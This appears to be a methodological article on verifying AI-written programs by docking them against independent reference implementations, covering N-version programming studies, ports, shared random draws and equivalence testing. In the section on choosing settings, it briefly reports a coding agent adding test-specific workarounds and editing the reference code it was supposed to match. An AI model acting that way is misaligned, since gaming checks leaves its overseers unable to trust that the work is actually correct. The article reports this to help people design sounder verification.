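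Downes and colleagues tested how much such details matter by rebuilding a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and score points when they match their partner. The original prompt told the language model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that prompt, 35 per cent of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the researchers addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M and reached agreement about three times faster. Six other variants, such as a different memory format, gave between 30 and 55 per cent, differences that chance could explain with so few runs. The researchers used a different language model from the original study, so the size of the effect may not carry over to that study.

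The original paper did include the instruction about the observer. A programmer could have overlooked it, because people reading a game description expect prompts to be addressed to a player. A complete specification can therefore still fail if a programmer misses a detail, and giving each kind of detail a fixed place might help. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether their format improves reconstruction.

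They did find that such details are usually missing. They reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and checked whether an independent programmer could determine each detail or would have to guess. Of the details about building prompts and handling replies, 77 per cent were not fully determined, and no paper fully specified its main call. Only one person did the scoring, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

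### Eighteen models rebuilt from their descriptions

Classical simulations have gaps in their descriptions too. In *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (2025), Grimm, Berger and colleagues report a 2009 test of how much these gaps matter. Researchers rebuilt 18 models that they had not helped to develop, 17 of them published. They rewrote each original description in the ODD format, then programmed the model in NetLogo and tried to reproduce at least one main result. For the published models, they started without the original code and asked for it in only two cases. Most were experienced modellers, but they had little or no experience with ODD or NetLogo.

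The study's text reports 15 successes, two partial successes and one failure, but its results table lists 14, two and two. Each replication took two to 12 days, five on average, and most of the models were fairly simple.

Eight of the original descriptions lacked key information. Six had missing or inconsistent equations or rules, four lacked parameter values, one lacked parameter ranges, and one was unclear about the order of events. According to the table, the researchers reproduced all ten models whose descriptions had no such gaps, but only four of the other eight. This suggests that incomplete descriptions were a major cause of failure, although researchers whose replications failed also had more reason to look for gaps. The study cannot show how much ODD helped, because nobody rebuilt the same models without it.

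Success also required only a qualitative match. Axelrod's culture model was among the successes, with no reported gaps. But in the 1996 comparison, the number of regions rose and then fell as the grid grew under both activation rules, so a replicator who aimed for that pattern could have used the wrong rule without noticing.

### How many shared failures independence predicts

Two authors can make the same mistake even when the specification is perfect. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The vote can't protect against an error if most versions fail on the same input. The usual benchmark is statistical independence, meaning that one program's failure on an input makes the others no more likely to fail on it.

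Suppose three programs run on the same 10,000 inputs and fail on 100, 200 and 300 of them. Their failure rates are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941094

The probability that exactly one fails is the sum of three cases, one for each program:

(0.01 × 0.98 × 0.97) + (0.99 × 0.02 × 0.97) + (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.057818

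The remaining probability, 0.001088, is the chance that at least two programs fail on the same input. Over 10,000 inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is about 11, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001088 × 0.998912), or about 3.3. If the programs failed together on 60 inputs, the count would be about 15 standard deviations above the expected count, and chance would not be a plausible explanation.

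If two programs fail independently, the expected number of shared failures is the product of their failure counts divided by the number of inputs. On 10,000 inputs, programs with 100 and 200 failures would share about two.

Two programs can share more failures than independence would predict even if their authors never communicated. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 inputs are difficult, and each program fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 50 inputs, so independence would predict 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 shared failures. The actual number will be about 25, a hundred times as many. Keeping the authors apart prevents copying, but it does not make hard or badly worded parts of the specification any easier.

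### The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repetition

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of independence in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program in Pascal without communicating. The program checked radar data against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. Once each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases. They counted a version as failing a case if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from those of a reference program. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

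*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers used the original specification, five agent systems and 23 language models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On the million test cases, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.36, which is 29 standard deviations lower.

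The total of 429 cases comes almost entirely from a single mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the two circles differ greatly in size. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, whereas the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

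There were 419 coincident failures among the programs in each language (Python, Rust and Pascal). The pairwise comparisons of Ron and colleagues imply that 16 of the 21 programs with any failures failed on exactly the same inputs: eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. If the candidate were one of these 16 and the reference were picked at random from the other 47 programs, the reference would fail on exactly the same inputs about a third of the time (15 in 47). In those cases, docking would probably find no difference, however many runs it used.

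A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. One rule concerns the angle formed by three points. A programmer can compare the inner angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees or the outer angle with one just above it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the specification required a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the methods can give different results near the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outer angle, while the reference implementation used the inner one. Ron and colleagues counted the differences as failures by Gemini's programs, although the specification's original wording allowed either method.

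They also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The mean number of failures per million cases fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The gain is real, but the mean exaggerates it because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting removed one-off errors like that program's because the other two programs in the group could outvote it, but it could not remove the circle mistake when two members had made it. The 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419.

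This experiment used one small specification, and each model wrote only one program per language. Its main finding agrees with the much broader study described next.

### What a different model, language or prompt adds

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of program pairs shared significantly more failures than they would if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, this rose to 72 per cent.

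They then measured how much of the potential benefit of voting remained despite these shared failures. Single programs solved 88 per cent of problems on average. Voting raised this to 90 per cent with three programs and 91 per cent with five, which was 43 and 44 per cent, respectively, of the gain expected if failures were independent.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
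| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

*Share of the potential gain from voting that Nogueira and colleagues measured.*

The choice of model had the largest effect, and prompt style made almost no difference. One of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions, so telling a model to be different does not seem to produce independent failures.

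Programs can also look more independent than they are. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, which required checking how values were connected on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns. Most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were.

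The twelve models were mostly small or from earlier generations, and weaker models tended to share more failures, so current systems may share fewer. Contest problems are unusually well specified, which removes one source of shared mistakes. The calculation also assumes that all tests of a given kind are equally hard, so some of the shared failures may come from difficult inputs, as in the example of the 100 hard cases.

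Voting also requires more than docking, since it needs a correct majority and docking needs only a disagreement. If two programs fail on the same input in different ways, voting may not give the right answer, but comparing their outputs will still show a difference. These studies counted failures without checking whether the wrong answers matched, so they overstate how much docking would miss, except where the programs have the same bug.

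### Choosing the second author

For an AI-written candidate, the best-supported choice is to have a model from another developer write the second program. The missile experiment supports this less strongly than the contest problems do. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65 per cent of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of those from different systems. Choosing a good system helped more. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million cases. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that their best pair of models was slightly less reliable than the stronger of the two alone (97 per cent against 98). A weak model is therefore a poor second author even if it comes from a different developer, because its errors will cause false alarms and it may still share the candidate's mistakes.

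The second implementation can also be in another programming language, which takes little extra work when an AI writes the code. Using a second language did not help with the circle mistake, which was an error of geometry, but it can reveal behaviour that comes from the programming platform. Grimm, Berger and colleagues describe a case from 2017 in which a team rebuilt a complex model in NetLogo, then rebuilt its own NetLogo version in Repast, a library for Java, and found that the two did not match. The team attributed the mismatch to the different programming styles the platforms require. NetLogo has many ready-made commands for agents, whereas a Repast programmer has to write more of them from scratch. Grimm, Berger and colleagues recommend programming a model's key behaviours in two languages to make sure the code does what the description requires. Similarly, two harnesses that call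 the same statistics library would share any bug in it.

A person has not learned to program from the same training data as the AI that wrote the candidate, so the two should share fewer mistakes. How many fewer is unknown, because neither of these studies paired human programs with AI ones. Knight and Leveson's students also had trouble with geometry, so a human author might also have made the circle mistake. Having a person write the code is also slow, since the 18 replications took five working days on average. A reasonable compromise may be to have a person write only the part where an error would matter most, such as the scoring rule of a harness, and to leave file handling and other routine work to an AI.

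Whoever writes the second program should not see the first, just as Axtell and Epstein avoided Axelrod's source code. Translating existing code is easier, but it tends to carry over the original's misreadings. A coding agent that can search a project's files may find the reference even if nobody intended it to, so it should work in a separate folder that contains only the specification. A separate folder does not help if the model has memorised a published reference.

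Other shared materials can also undermine independence. Ron and colleagues gave every agent the same 15 worked examples and the same ready-made comparison function. These prevent trivial mismatches, but an error in them would affect every program. A specification should also define the required result and leave the method open wherever it can, because both implementers would probably copy a wrong formula. "The smallest circle that contains all three points" is a good definition, and a worked example with a long, flat triangle would make it harder to misread.

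Finally, both authors can list the specification's ambiguities before they write any code. Downes and colleagues kept a similar list in their review. They recorded a "decision point" wherever two programmers could make different choices without contradicting a paper's text, and found 705 in the 28 papers, about 25 per paper. For docking, each author would go through the specification alone and write down every such point and the reading they would choose. The person responsible for the specification then compares the lists, decides each point and gives both authors the same revised text. No study has measured how many errors this prevents, but it takes little work and catches some ambiguities that would otherwise be found only after the outputs differ. It can also reveal an ambiguity that both authors would have resolved in the same wrong way, as long as at least one of them notices that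 there is a choice.

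## Choosing which outputs to compare and under which settings

Ideally, the comparison between the two programs' outputs doesn't depend on chance. If both programs receive the same input and make no random choices, the reference and a faithful candidate should both give exactly the output that the specification requires. Even a single difference then needs explaining, because chance can't have caused it.

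### AI-written ports that had to match exactly

Several programmers have recently held AI-written code to this standard. Most of their projects were *ports*, which translate an existing program into another language. The two versions are therefore less independent than recommended for docking, but the same methods of comparison apply.

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling directed two coding agents to translate part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser, from C++ to Rust. They translated about 25,000 lines in two weeks. This part of the engine reads a script, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. Kling required both versions to produce identical trees and identical bytecode. Comparing the trees as well as the bytecode helps locate faults, because if the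 trees match but the bytecode differs, the fault is in the second stage. More than 65,000 tests showed no regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script they processed. Ladybird (2026) reports that the Rust version is now on by default.

To get this precision, Kling had to make the Rust code imitate details of the C++ code, such as how it allocates temporary storage. Someone working only from a specification would probably make different choices, and the bytecode would then differ even if both programs were correct. Exact comparison therefore suits outputs that the specification fully determines.

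The output to compare should be one on which any two correct implementations agree. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used the established compiler GCC as the reference for one that AI agents had written from scratch. Two correct compilers can turn the same source code into different machine code, so he compared what the compiled program did. He built most of the Linux kernel with GCC and a random selection of its files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, he rebuilt some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Similarly, two graders may word their explanations differently, but they should reach the same verdict on the same answer.

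Even exact comparisons usually have to ignore some of the output. Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, had AI agents convert 12 files of a quantum-chemistry package from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008. They counted a change in the twelfth decimal place of an energy as a failure. The logs also contained times and computer names, which vary from run to run, so a filter kept only the chemical results. In 612 test runs, no chemical result differed. But the filter could have bugs too, and at one point it reported clean runs as failures because it did not recognise one timing format. A filter that discarded too much would be worse, since it would hide real differences.

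Two outputs can also match exactly when both were produced with the same mistake. For three of the files, the agents had left out the same compiler option when building the old and new versions. The outputs agreed, and the problem surfaced only when the team standardised the option.

Requiring exactly equal outputs can be too strict when programs do their arithmetic in a different order. Computers round after each operation, so in standard double precision (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Shen and colleagues avoided this by forbidding any rearrangement of the arithmetic. Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026) could not do the same in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* because they wanted code that runs efficiently on graphics processors. They gave the original rain model and its AI-written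 translations the same input, and the outputs agreed almost to the limit of the computer's precision. In a long simulation, a rounding difference can grow once it changes a yes-or-no decision, so it is safer to give both programs the same state before each step and compare them after it.

### Sharing the random draws

Programs that involve chance can still produce identical outputs if they receive the same random numbers. A programmer who blogs as vjeux used this approach when Claude ported a Pokémon battle simulator from JavaScript to Rust. With the same seed, both versions should produce the same battle. When they did not, a script printed every random draw and action for a single step, which helped Claude find where the versions began to differ. The first difference is the one to investigate, since it may have caused all the later ones.

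The programmer began with 100 battles and worked up to 2.4 million, while Claude fixed hundreds of faults. At the end, 80 battles still diverged, or one in 30,000. A batch of 100 battles has about a one in 300 chance of containing a divergence that rare, so 100 exact matches can be weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

Sharing a seed worked here because the Rust code followed the JavaScript method by method and drew its random numbers in the same order. Separately written programs usually draw them in different orders. A seed fixes a list of numbers, and a program takes the next one whenever it needs one. Suppose that, for every question, two harnesses each choose a worked example to show and a position from A to D for the correct answer. The seed gives both of them 0.62, 0.17, 0.91 and 0.35. A number below 0.25 means position A, from 0.25 up to 0.5 means B, and so on.

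| Decision | Harness that finishes question 1 first | Harness that chooses all the examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Example for question 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Answer position for question 1 | 0.17 (A) | 0.91 (D) |
| Example for question 2 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Answer position for question 2 | 0.35 (B) | 0.35 (B) |

*An invented example. Both harnesses could be faithful to the same specification.*

A single extra random draw can have the same effect. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated vaccine that does nothing. Adding it to an epidemic model should not change the epidemic, but the program makes an extra draw for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine worked. This shifts all the later draws, so incubation periods, recoveries and contacts get different random numbers and the epidemic takes a different course.

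One remedy is to separate the draws. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, give each kind of decision its own stream of numbers. At every time step the stream jumps to a new position that depends only on the time, and each agent has a fixed slot in the numbers that follow. The draw that decides whether a certain agent falls ill on day 12 is then the same whatever else has happened. Buffalo and colleagues go further and calculate each number directly from the seed and the name of the event:

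*U* = *g*(*s*, event)

Here *s* is the seed and *g* is a fixed function that returns a random-looking number between 0 and 1. In the harness example, one event might be "answer position, question 2", and the order in which the programs reached it would no longer matter.

Both groups wanted to compare two scenarios in one simulation, so using their methods on two separate programs is an extension. The specification would have to list the event names and define how a random number becomes a choice. Otherwise, one author might map low numbers to A and the other might map them to D. A tester could check the setup by adding an unused random draw to one program, which should leave its output unchanged.

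Comparing two programs that share random draws cannot reveal a fault in the function that supplies the draws. If that function returned low numbers too often, both programs would be skewed in the same way. It is still worth doing some runs in which each program uses its own generator.

### Focal measures

Sometimes the researcher can't remove the randomness, because the reference is too hard to modify or because the random choices come from a language model whose responses nobody recorded. The researcher then has to reduce each run to a few numbers and compare the distributions of those numbers. An output summary chosen for this purpose is called a *focal measure*.

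In *Model-independent comparison of simulation output*, Fachada and colleagues chose 36 focal measures for PPHPC, a predator-prey simulation later used to test AI-written code, with six measures for each of its six outputs. Four were the highest and lowest values and the time steps at which they occurred. The other two were the mean and standard deviation in the *steady state*, after the model has settled down. For these two, they left out the first 1,000 steps under one parameter set and the first 2,000 under the other, because the early swings would distort both figures.

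Each 4,000-step run supplies only one independent value for each measure, so thirty runs supply thirty. The number of prey at one step depends heavily on the number at the step before, so treating the steps as 4,000 separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

Overall accuracy would be a poor focal measure to use alone for an evaluation harness, because two scoring errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Comparing the accuracy on each topic and the numbers of refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers would show more, although nobody has tested which of these measures catch the most errors.

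### Comparing whole series with principal components

Choosing focal measures takes knowledge of the program, and it is easy to leave out the one that matters. Fachada and colleagues therefore propose starting from the complete output. Their method has five steps:

1. Take one output, such as the number of prey. Make a table with a row for each run of either program and a column for each time step. Thirty runs per program and 4,001 recorded values per run give 60 rows and 4,001 columns.
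2. Subtract each column's average, so that every entry shows how far a run was above or below the average at that moment.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between runs, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first *principal component*. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each run gets a score on each component.
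4. Keep as many components as it takes to account for at least 90 per cent of the total variance. If λ*ₖ* is the variance of the scores on component *k*, that component's share is λ*ₖ* divided by the sum of all the λs.
5. Compare the two programs' scores. A *t-test* compares their averages on the first component, and a related test called MANOVA compares their averages on all the retained components together.

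Steps 2 to 4 do not take into account which program produced each row. But if the programs behave very differently, that difference will often be the largest source of variation in the table, and the first component will separate them.

To get a single answer for all six outputs, Fachada and colleagues scale the series and join them end to end, which makes one row of 24,006 values per run. They replace each value *x* with

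(*x* − mean) / (maximum − minimum)

where the mean, maximum and minimum are those of the same output in the same run. This stops outputs with large numbers from dominating, but it also removes information. If a candidate reported every value 10 units too high, or exactly twice too high, its scaled series would be identical to a correct one. The separate comparisons use unscaled values and do not have this blind spot, so the joined comparison should not replace them.

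### Three Java versions with known differences

Fachada and colleagues tried both approaches on programs whose differences they already knew. They compared the NetLogo version of PPHPC, which served as the reference, with three Java versions. The first was faithful to the reference. The second sorted the animals by energy before they acted instead of shuffling them. In the third, food grew back one step early, after 9 steps instead of 10 (or 14 instead of 15 under the second parameter set).

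With 30 runs of each program on a 400 by 400 grid, 5 of the 36 focal measures had p-values below 0.05 for the faithful version, 18 for the unshuffled one and 30 for the one with early regrowth. Five is more than the roughly two that chance alone would produce in 36 tests, but the measures overlap. Two of the five, the highest amount of available food and the lowest average wait for food to regrow, are nearly the same thing and had the same p-value of 0.011. The next section covers the problem of running many tests at once.

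Someone who had compared only the average number of prey would have accepted the unshuffled version. Its average number of prey in the steady state did not differ detectably from the reference (p = 0.21), and neither did any of the six standard deviations, but its average number of predators did differ (p < 0.00000001).

The principal components of the joined output gave these p-values:

| Java version | Test | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
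|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | First component | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Faithful | All retained components | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.00003 |
| Unshuffled | First component | 0.90 | 0.39 | below 0.00001 |
| Unshuffled | All retained components | 0.056 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Early regrowth | First component | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Early regrowth | All retained components | 0.0005 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

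*Results of Fachada and colleagues for the 400 by 400 grid under the first parameter set.*

With ten runs, tests on the joined output did not detect the unshuffled version, though the second came close. Tested separately, the number of predators and the average energy of the prey both gave p-values far below 0.001. The focal measures also showed the difference, with 13 of 36 p-values below 0.05.

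With 100 runs, MANOVA had the opposite problem and rejected the faithful version. Fachada and colleagues traced the rejection to the average energy of the prey, mainly to a component that accounted for 2.4 per cent of that output's variance. They regard it as a false alarm, which may be right, but chance alone rarely produces a p-value as small as 0.00003. The same output gave p-values of 0.004 and 0.005 on the largest grid, so the two trusted programs may have a real but tiny difference. In either case, a sensible user would want to know the size of the difference before rejecting the candidate.

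Anyone planning a docking exercise can repeat this experiment on a small scale by planting a few errors in a copy of the reference and seeing which measures reveal them. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, a guide to AI-written ports, similarly recommends running the check first on the original program, which should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, which should fail. For a harness, the planted errors might include counting refusals as correct or dropping the last question.

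### Choosing the settings

Fachada and colleagues recommend using at least two parameter sets that make the program behave in noticeably different ways. A clear mismatch under one setting is enough to show that two programs differ, but no number of matches proves that they are the same. Their results show why a single setting is risky. Under the first parameter set, early regrowth changed the results more than the missing shuffle did. Under the second, the missing shuffle had the larger effect, probably because more animals were competing for food and because regrowth after 14 steps instead of 15 is a smaller proportional change than 9 instead of 10. On the smallest grid under the second set, the joined output did not reveal the early regrowth.

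AI agents that choose their own tests may not vary the settings enough. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Claude write a program that predicts properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and compare it with an established program called CLASS. For a while Claude tested only one combination of parameters, which hid bugs. The finished program came within 1 per cent of CLASS across its various outputs, but it still did not match CLASS well enough in some regimes.

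The settings should also include extremes, such as long, realistic runs, because some code executes only under heavy load. Randomly generated inputs are no substitute for such runs. In the chemistry project, the agents tested one converted file on 10,000 synthetic cases and found no difference, but the file had a serious fault in code that runs only after a long calculation has filled a block of memory. The package's standard tests exposed the fault immediately, when the converted code gave an energy of −61.29 instead of the original's −37.17.

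Extreme settings can also be too easy to match, like the ones in the Sugarscape comparison where every run ended in a single culture. Testing a harness with only blank responses would show whether it handles blanks, but not whether it can score an ordinary answer. Useful extremes for a harness might include a topic with no questions, a score exactly on the threshold and a response cut off in the middle.

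Finally, some settings should stay hidden from the candidate's author until the program is finished. In the Pokémon project, Claude sometimes added a workaround to make one test pass, and occasionally changed the original code it was supposed to match. A coding agent should therefore have no permission to edit the reference, and the final comparison should use seeds and parameter values the agent has never seen. Even an honest author tends to fix what the tests reveal and miss the rest. When an Anthropic engineer ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, the new version passed the entire existing test suite, but 19 regressions surfaced after the team adopted it.

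If a hidden setting exposes a fault and the author uses the result to correct the program, that setting becomes an ordinary test, and the next comparison needs new hidden settings.

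## Choosing the test, the tolerance and the number of runs

After both programs have run, someone must decide how close their results need to be to count as a match. In most docking exercises, the candidate passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference, so weaker evidence makes it easier to pass.

### How weak tests favour the candidate

Suppose the candidate's true average differs from the reference's by half a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much results vary from run to run. A test at the 5 per cent level misses this difference about 80 per cent of the time with ten runs of each program, half the time with 30 runs and 6 per cent of the time with 100. A developer who wants the candidate to pass therefore has a reason to do few runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on language models shrunk to cost less to run, makes the same point: "with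 a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

Axtell and colleagues saw this incentive in 1996 and suggested reversing the null hypothesis, so that the researcher would assume the programs differ and test whether the data can reject that assumption. Because no data can rule out every tiny difference, the null hypothesis would be that the programs differ by more than a set tolerance, which they called X per cent. (Their footnote has "no more than", which appears to be a slip.) They doubted that a convenient formula would exist, because simulation results often do not follow a bell curve.

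A lower significance level makes docking more lenient, because a significant difference means failure. In most research a lower level is more demanding, because a discovery needs stronger evidence. Fachada and colleagues used a level of 0.01 when they compared AI-written predator-prey programs with their reference, and 20 programs matched. At 0.05, only 17 would have matched. One GPT-4.1 program, with a p-value of 0.033, would have failed and ended that model's perfect record, and Mistral Large would have kept only one of its three matches. These three programs may still be faithful, since running two tests on each of 20 faithful programs at the 0.05 level would produce two false alarms on average.

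False alarms are a serious problem when there are many measures. A faithful candidate put through 36 independent tests at the 5 per cent level has an 84 per cent chance of failing at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0014. This prevents most false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. With 30 runs of each program, a single test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.72 SDs. After the correction, the difference must be 1.04 SDs for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

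Fachada and colleagues used a milder method, the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times the significance level, divided by *m*. It then rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. However, it can only raise p-values, so it too can only help a candidate pass. If a researcher corrects the results of several candidates together, each candidate's verdict also depends on the others' results.

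In their earlier work on comparing simulation output, Fachada and colleagues often prefer to report uncorrected p-values and interpret them together. If the programs match, about 5 per cent of the p-values should be below 0.05, and none should remain significant after a Bonferroni-type correction. They treat each parameter set as a separate experiment, so good results under one set cannot offset a failure under another.

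### What each test can detect

The t-test is usually the most powerful way to compare averages when results are roughly bell-shaped. When samples are small, contain outliers or have only a few distinct values, Fachada and colleagues suggest tests that do not assume a particular distribution.

One of these is the Mann-Whitney test, which Axtell and colleagues used for their sets of ten runs. Dividing its count of pairs by the total number of pairs gives an estimate of

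P(*X* < *Y*) + ½ P(*X* = *Y*)

where *X* is the result of a random run of the reference and *Y* that of a random run of the candidate. If the programs behave alike, this equals one half. With ten runs each, the test rejects only if one program gives the higher result in at least 77 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. The test can miss a difference in spread. If the candidate's results centre on the right value but vary twice as much, the probability is still one half.

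The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can detect differences in centre, spread or shape, but it has less power to detect any particular difference than a test designed for it. With *n* runs of each program, the gap must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) to be significant, which is 0.19 for 100 runs. If both programs give bell-shaped results with the same average, but one has twice the SD of the other, the true gap is only 0.16, and the test could easily miss it even with 100 runs. A direct comparison of the two SDs would usually find the difference with 30. Choosing a measure for each kind of error that matters is therefore better than relying on one general test.

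The *energy test*, which Fachada and colleagues used on the AI-written programs, can compare several measures at once. It is based on distances between runs:

*E* = 2 × mean |*x* − *y*| − mean |*x* − *x*′| − mean |*y* − *y*′|

Here *x* and *x*′ are runs of the reference, and *y* and *y*′ are runs of the candidate. The first mean covers all pairs with one run from each program. The other two cover all pairs within one program, including each run paired with itself. Suppose the reference gives 10 and 12 and the candidate gives 15 and 17. The distances between the programs are 5, 7, 3 and 5, with a mean of 5. The mean distance within each program is 1, so *E* = 2 × 5 − 1 − 1 = 8. If each run has several numbers, the distance between two runs is the straight-line distance. With unlimited runs, *E* would be zero only if the two programs' results had identical distributions.

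A *permutation test* turns *E* into a p-value. If the programs behave alike, it should not matter which program produced which run, so the researcher shuffles the labels and recalculates *E*. In this example, the four runs can be labelled in six ways, with two as the reference's and two as the candidate's. Two of these labellings, including the actual one, give *E* = 8, and the other four give *E* = 2. The p-value is 2/6, or 0.33, even though every result from the candidate is higher than every result from the reference. With three runs each, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, so no candidate could fail at the 5 per cent level, however wrong its results. With 30 runs each, there are too many labellings to try, so the software usually tries a random selection.

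In the predator-prey experiment, each point was one run's scores on enough principal components to explain at least 80 per cent of the variance. The test could not detect differences that appeared only in the remaining components.

### The equivalence test

When Axtell and colleagues called for a reversed test, researchers who compare generic drugs with the originals already had one. It is called *two one-sided tests* (TOST), and Schuirmann described it in 1987. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains how to use it for programs whose results vary between runs.

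The researcher first chooses a tolerance, δ. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the candidate's average is too low by δ or more, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is too high by δ or more. The candidate passes only if both tests reject at the 5 per cent level. There is an equivalent method that is easier to read. The researcher calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference in averages and checks that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is

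*D* ± *t* × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *D* is the observed difference, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two SDs, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. The multiplier *t* is about 1.65 for large samples and slightly higher for small ones.

Suppose a model averages 71.0 per cent accuracy on the reference harness and 71.4 per cent on the candidate. The SD between runs is 2 points on both, and the tolerance is 1 point.

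| Runs of each program | p-value of the difference test | Difference test | 90% interval, in points | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.44 | Pass | −0.46 to 1.26 | Fail |
| 100 | 0.16 | Pass | −0.07 to 0.87 | Pass |
| 300 | 0.015 | Fail | 0.13 to 0.67 | Pass |

The observed difference is the same in every row, but with more runs the difference test goes from pass to fail and the equivalence test goes from fail to pass. The two results at 300 runs are compatible, because the difference is real but too small to matter. An equivalence test would suit a case like the faithful Java version of the predator-prey model, which one test rejected only after 100 runs. With 30 runs, the interval includes both zero and values above the tolerance, so failing the equivalence test leaves open whether the harnesses differ.

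Results that don't follow a bell curve have turned out to be a manageable problem, at least for averages. Knopov and Shvai simulated experiments with strongly skewed results and with frequent extreme values. When the true difference equalled the tolerance, the test wrongly declared equivalence at most 5.3 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent.

For other measures, such as medians, a researcher can use the *bootstrap*, as Axtell and colleagues suggested. The researcher repeatedly draws new samples from the existing runs, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 90 per cent of these differences forms the interval. But the bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of runs. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations, 95 per cent intervals based on two runs per method contained the true difference only 84 per cent of the time.

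A candidate can have the right average and the wrong spread, so each important measure needs its own tolerance. If the candidate must pass on every measure, no correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a candidate that is unacceptable on any measure has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that measure's test. However, requiring a pass on every measure also makes a faithful candidate more likely to fail. If there are six independent measures and it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each, it has only a 26 per cent chance of passing all six.

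### How many runs are enough

The necessary number of runs depends on the size of the difference relative to the SD. For a difference test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, each program needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

runs, where *d* is the true difference in SDs. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the power. Setting *n* to 30 gives the 0.72 SDs mentioned above.

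For an equivalence test with a tolerance of *m* SDs, the number is about

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*² = 17.1 / *m*²

if the programs have exactly the same average. A faithful candidate should meet this condition, but one with a small, harmless difference needs many more runs.

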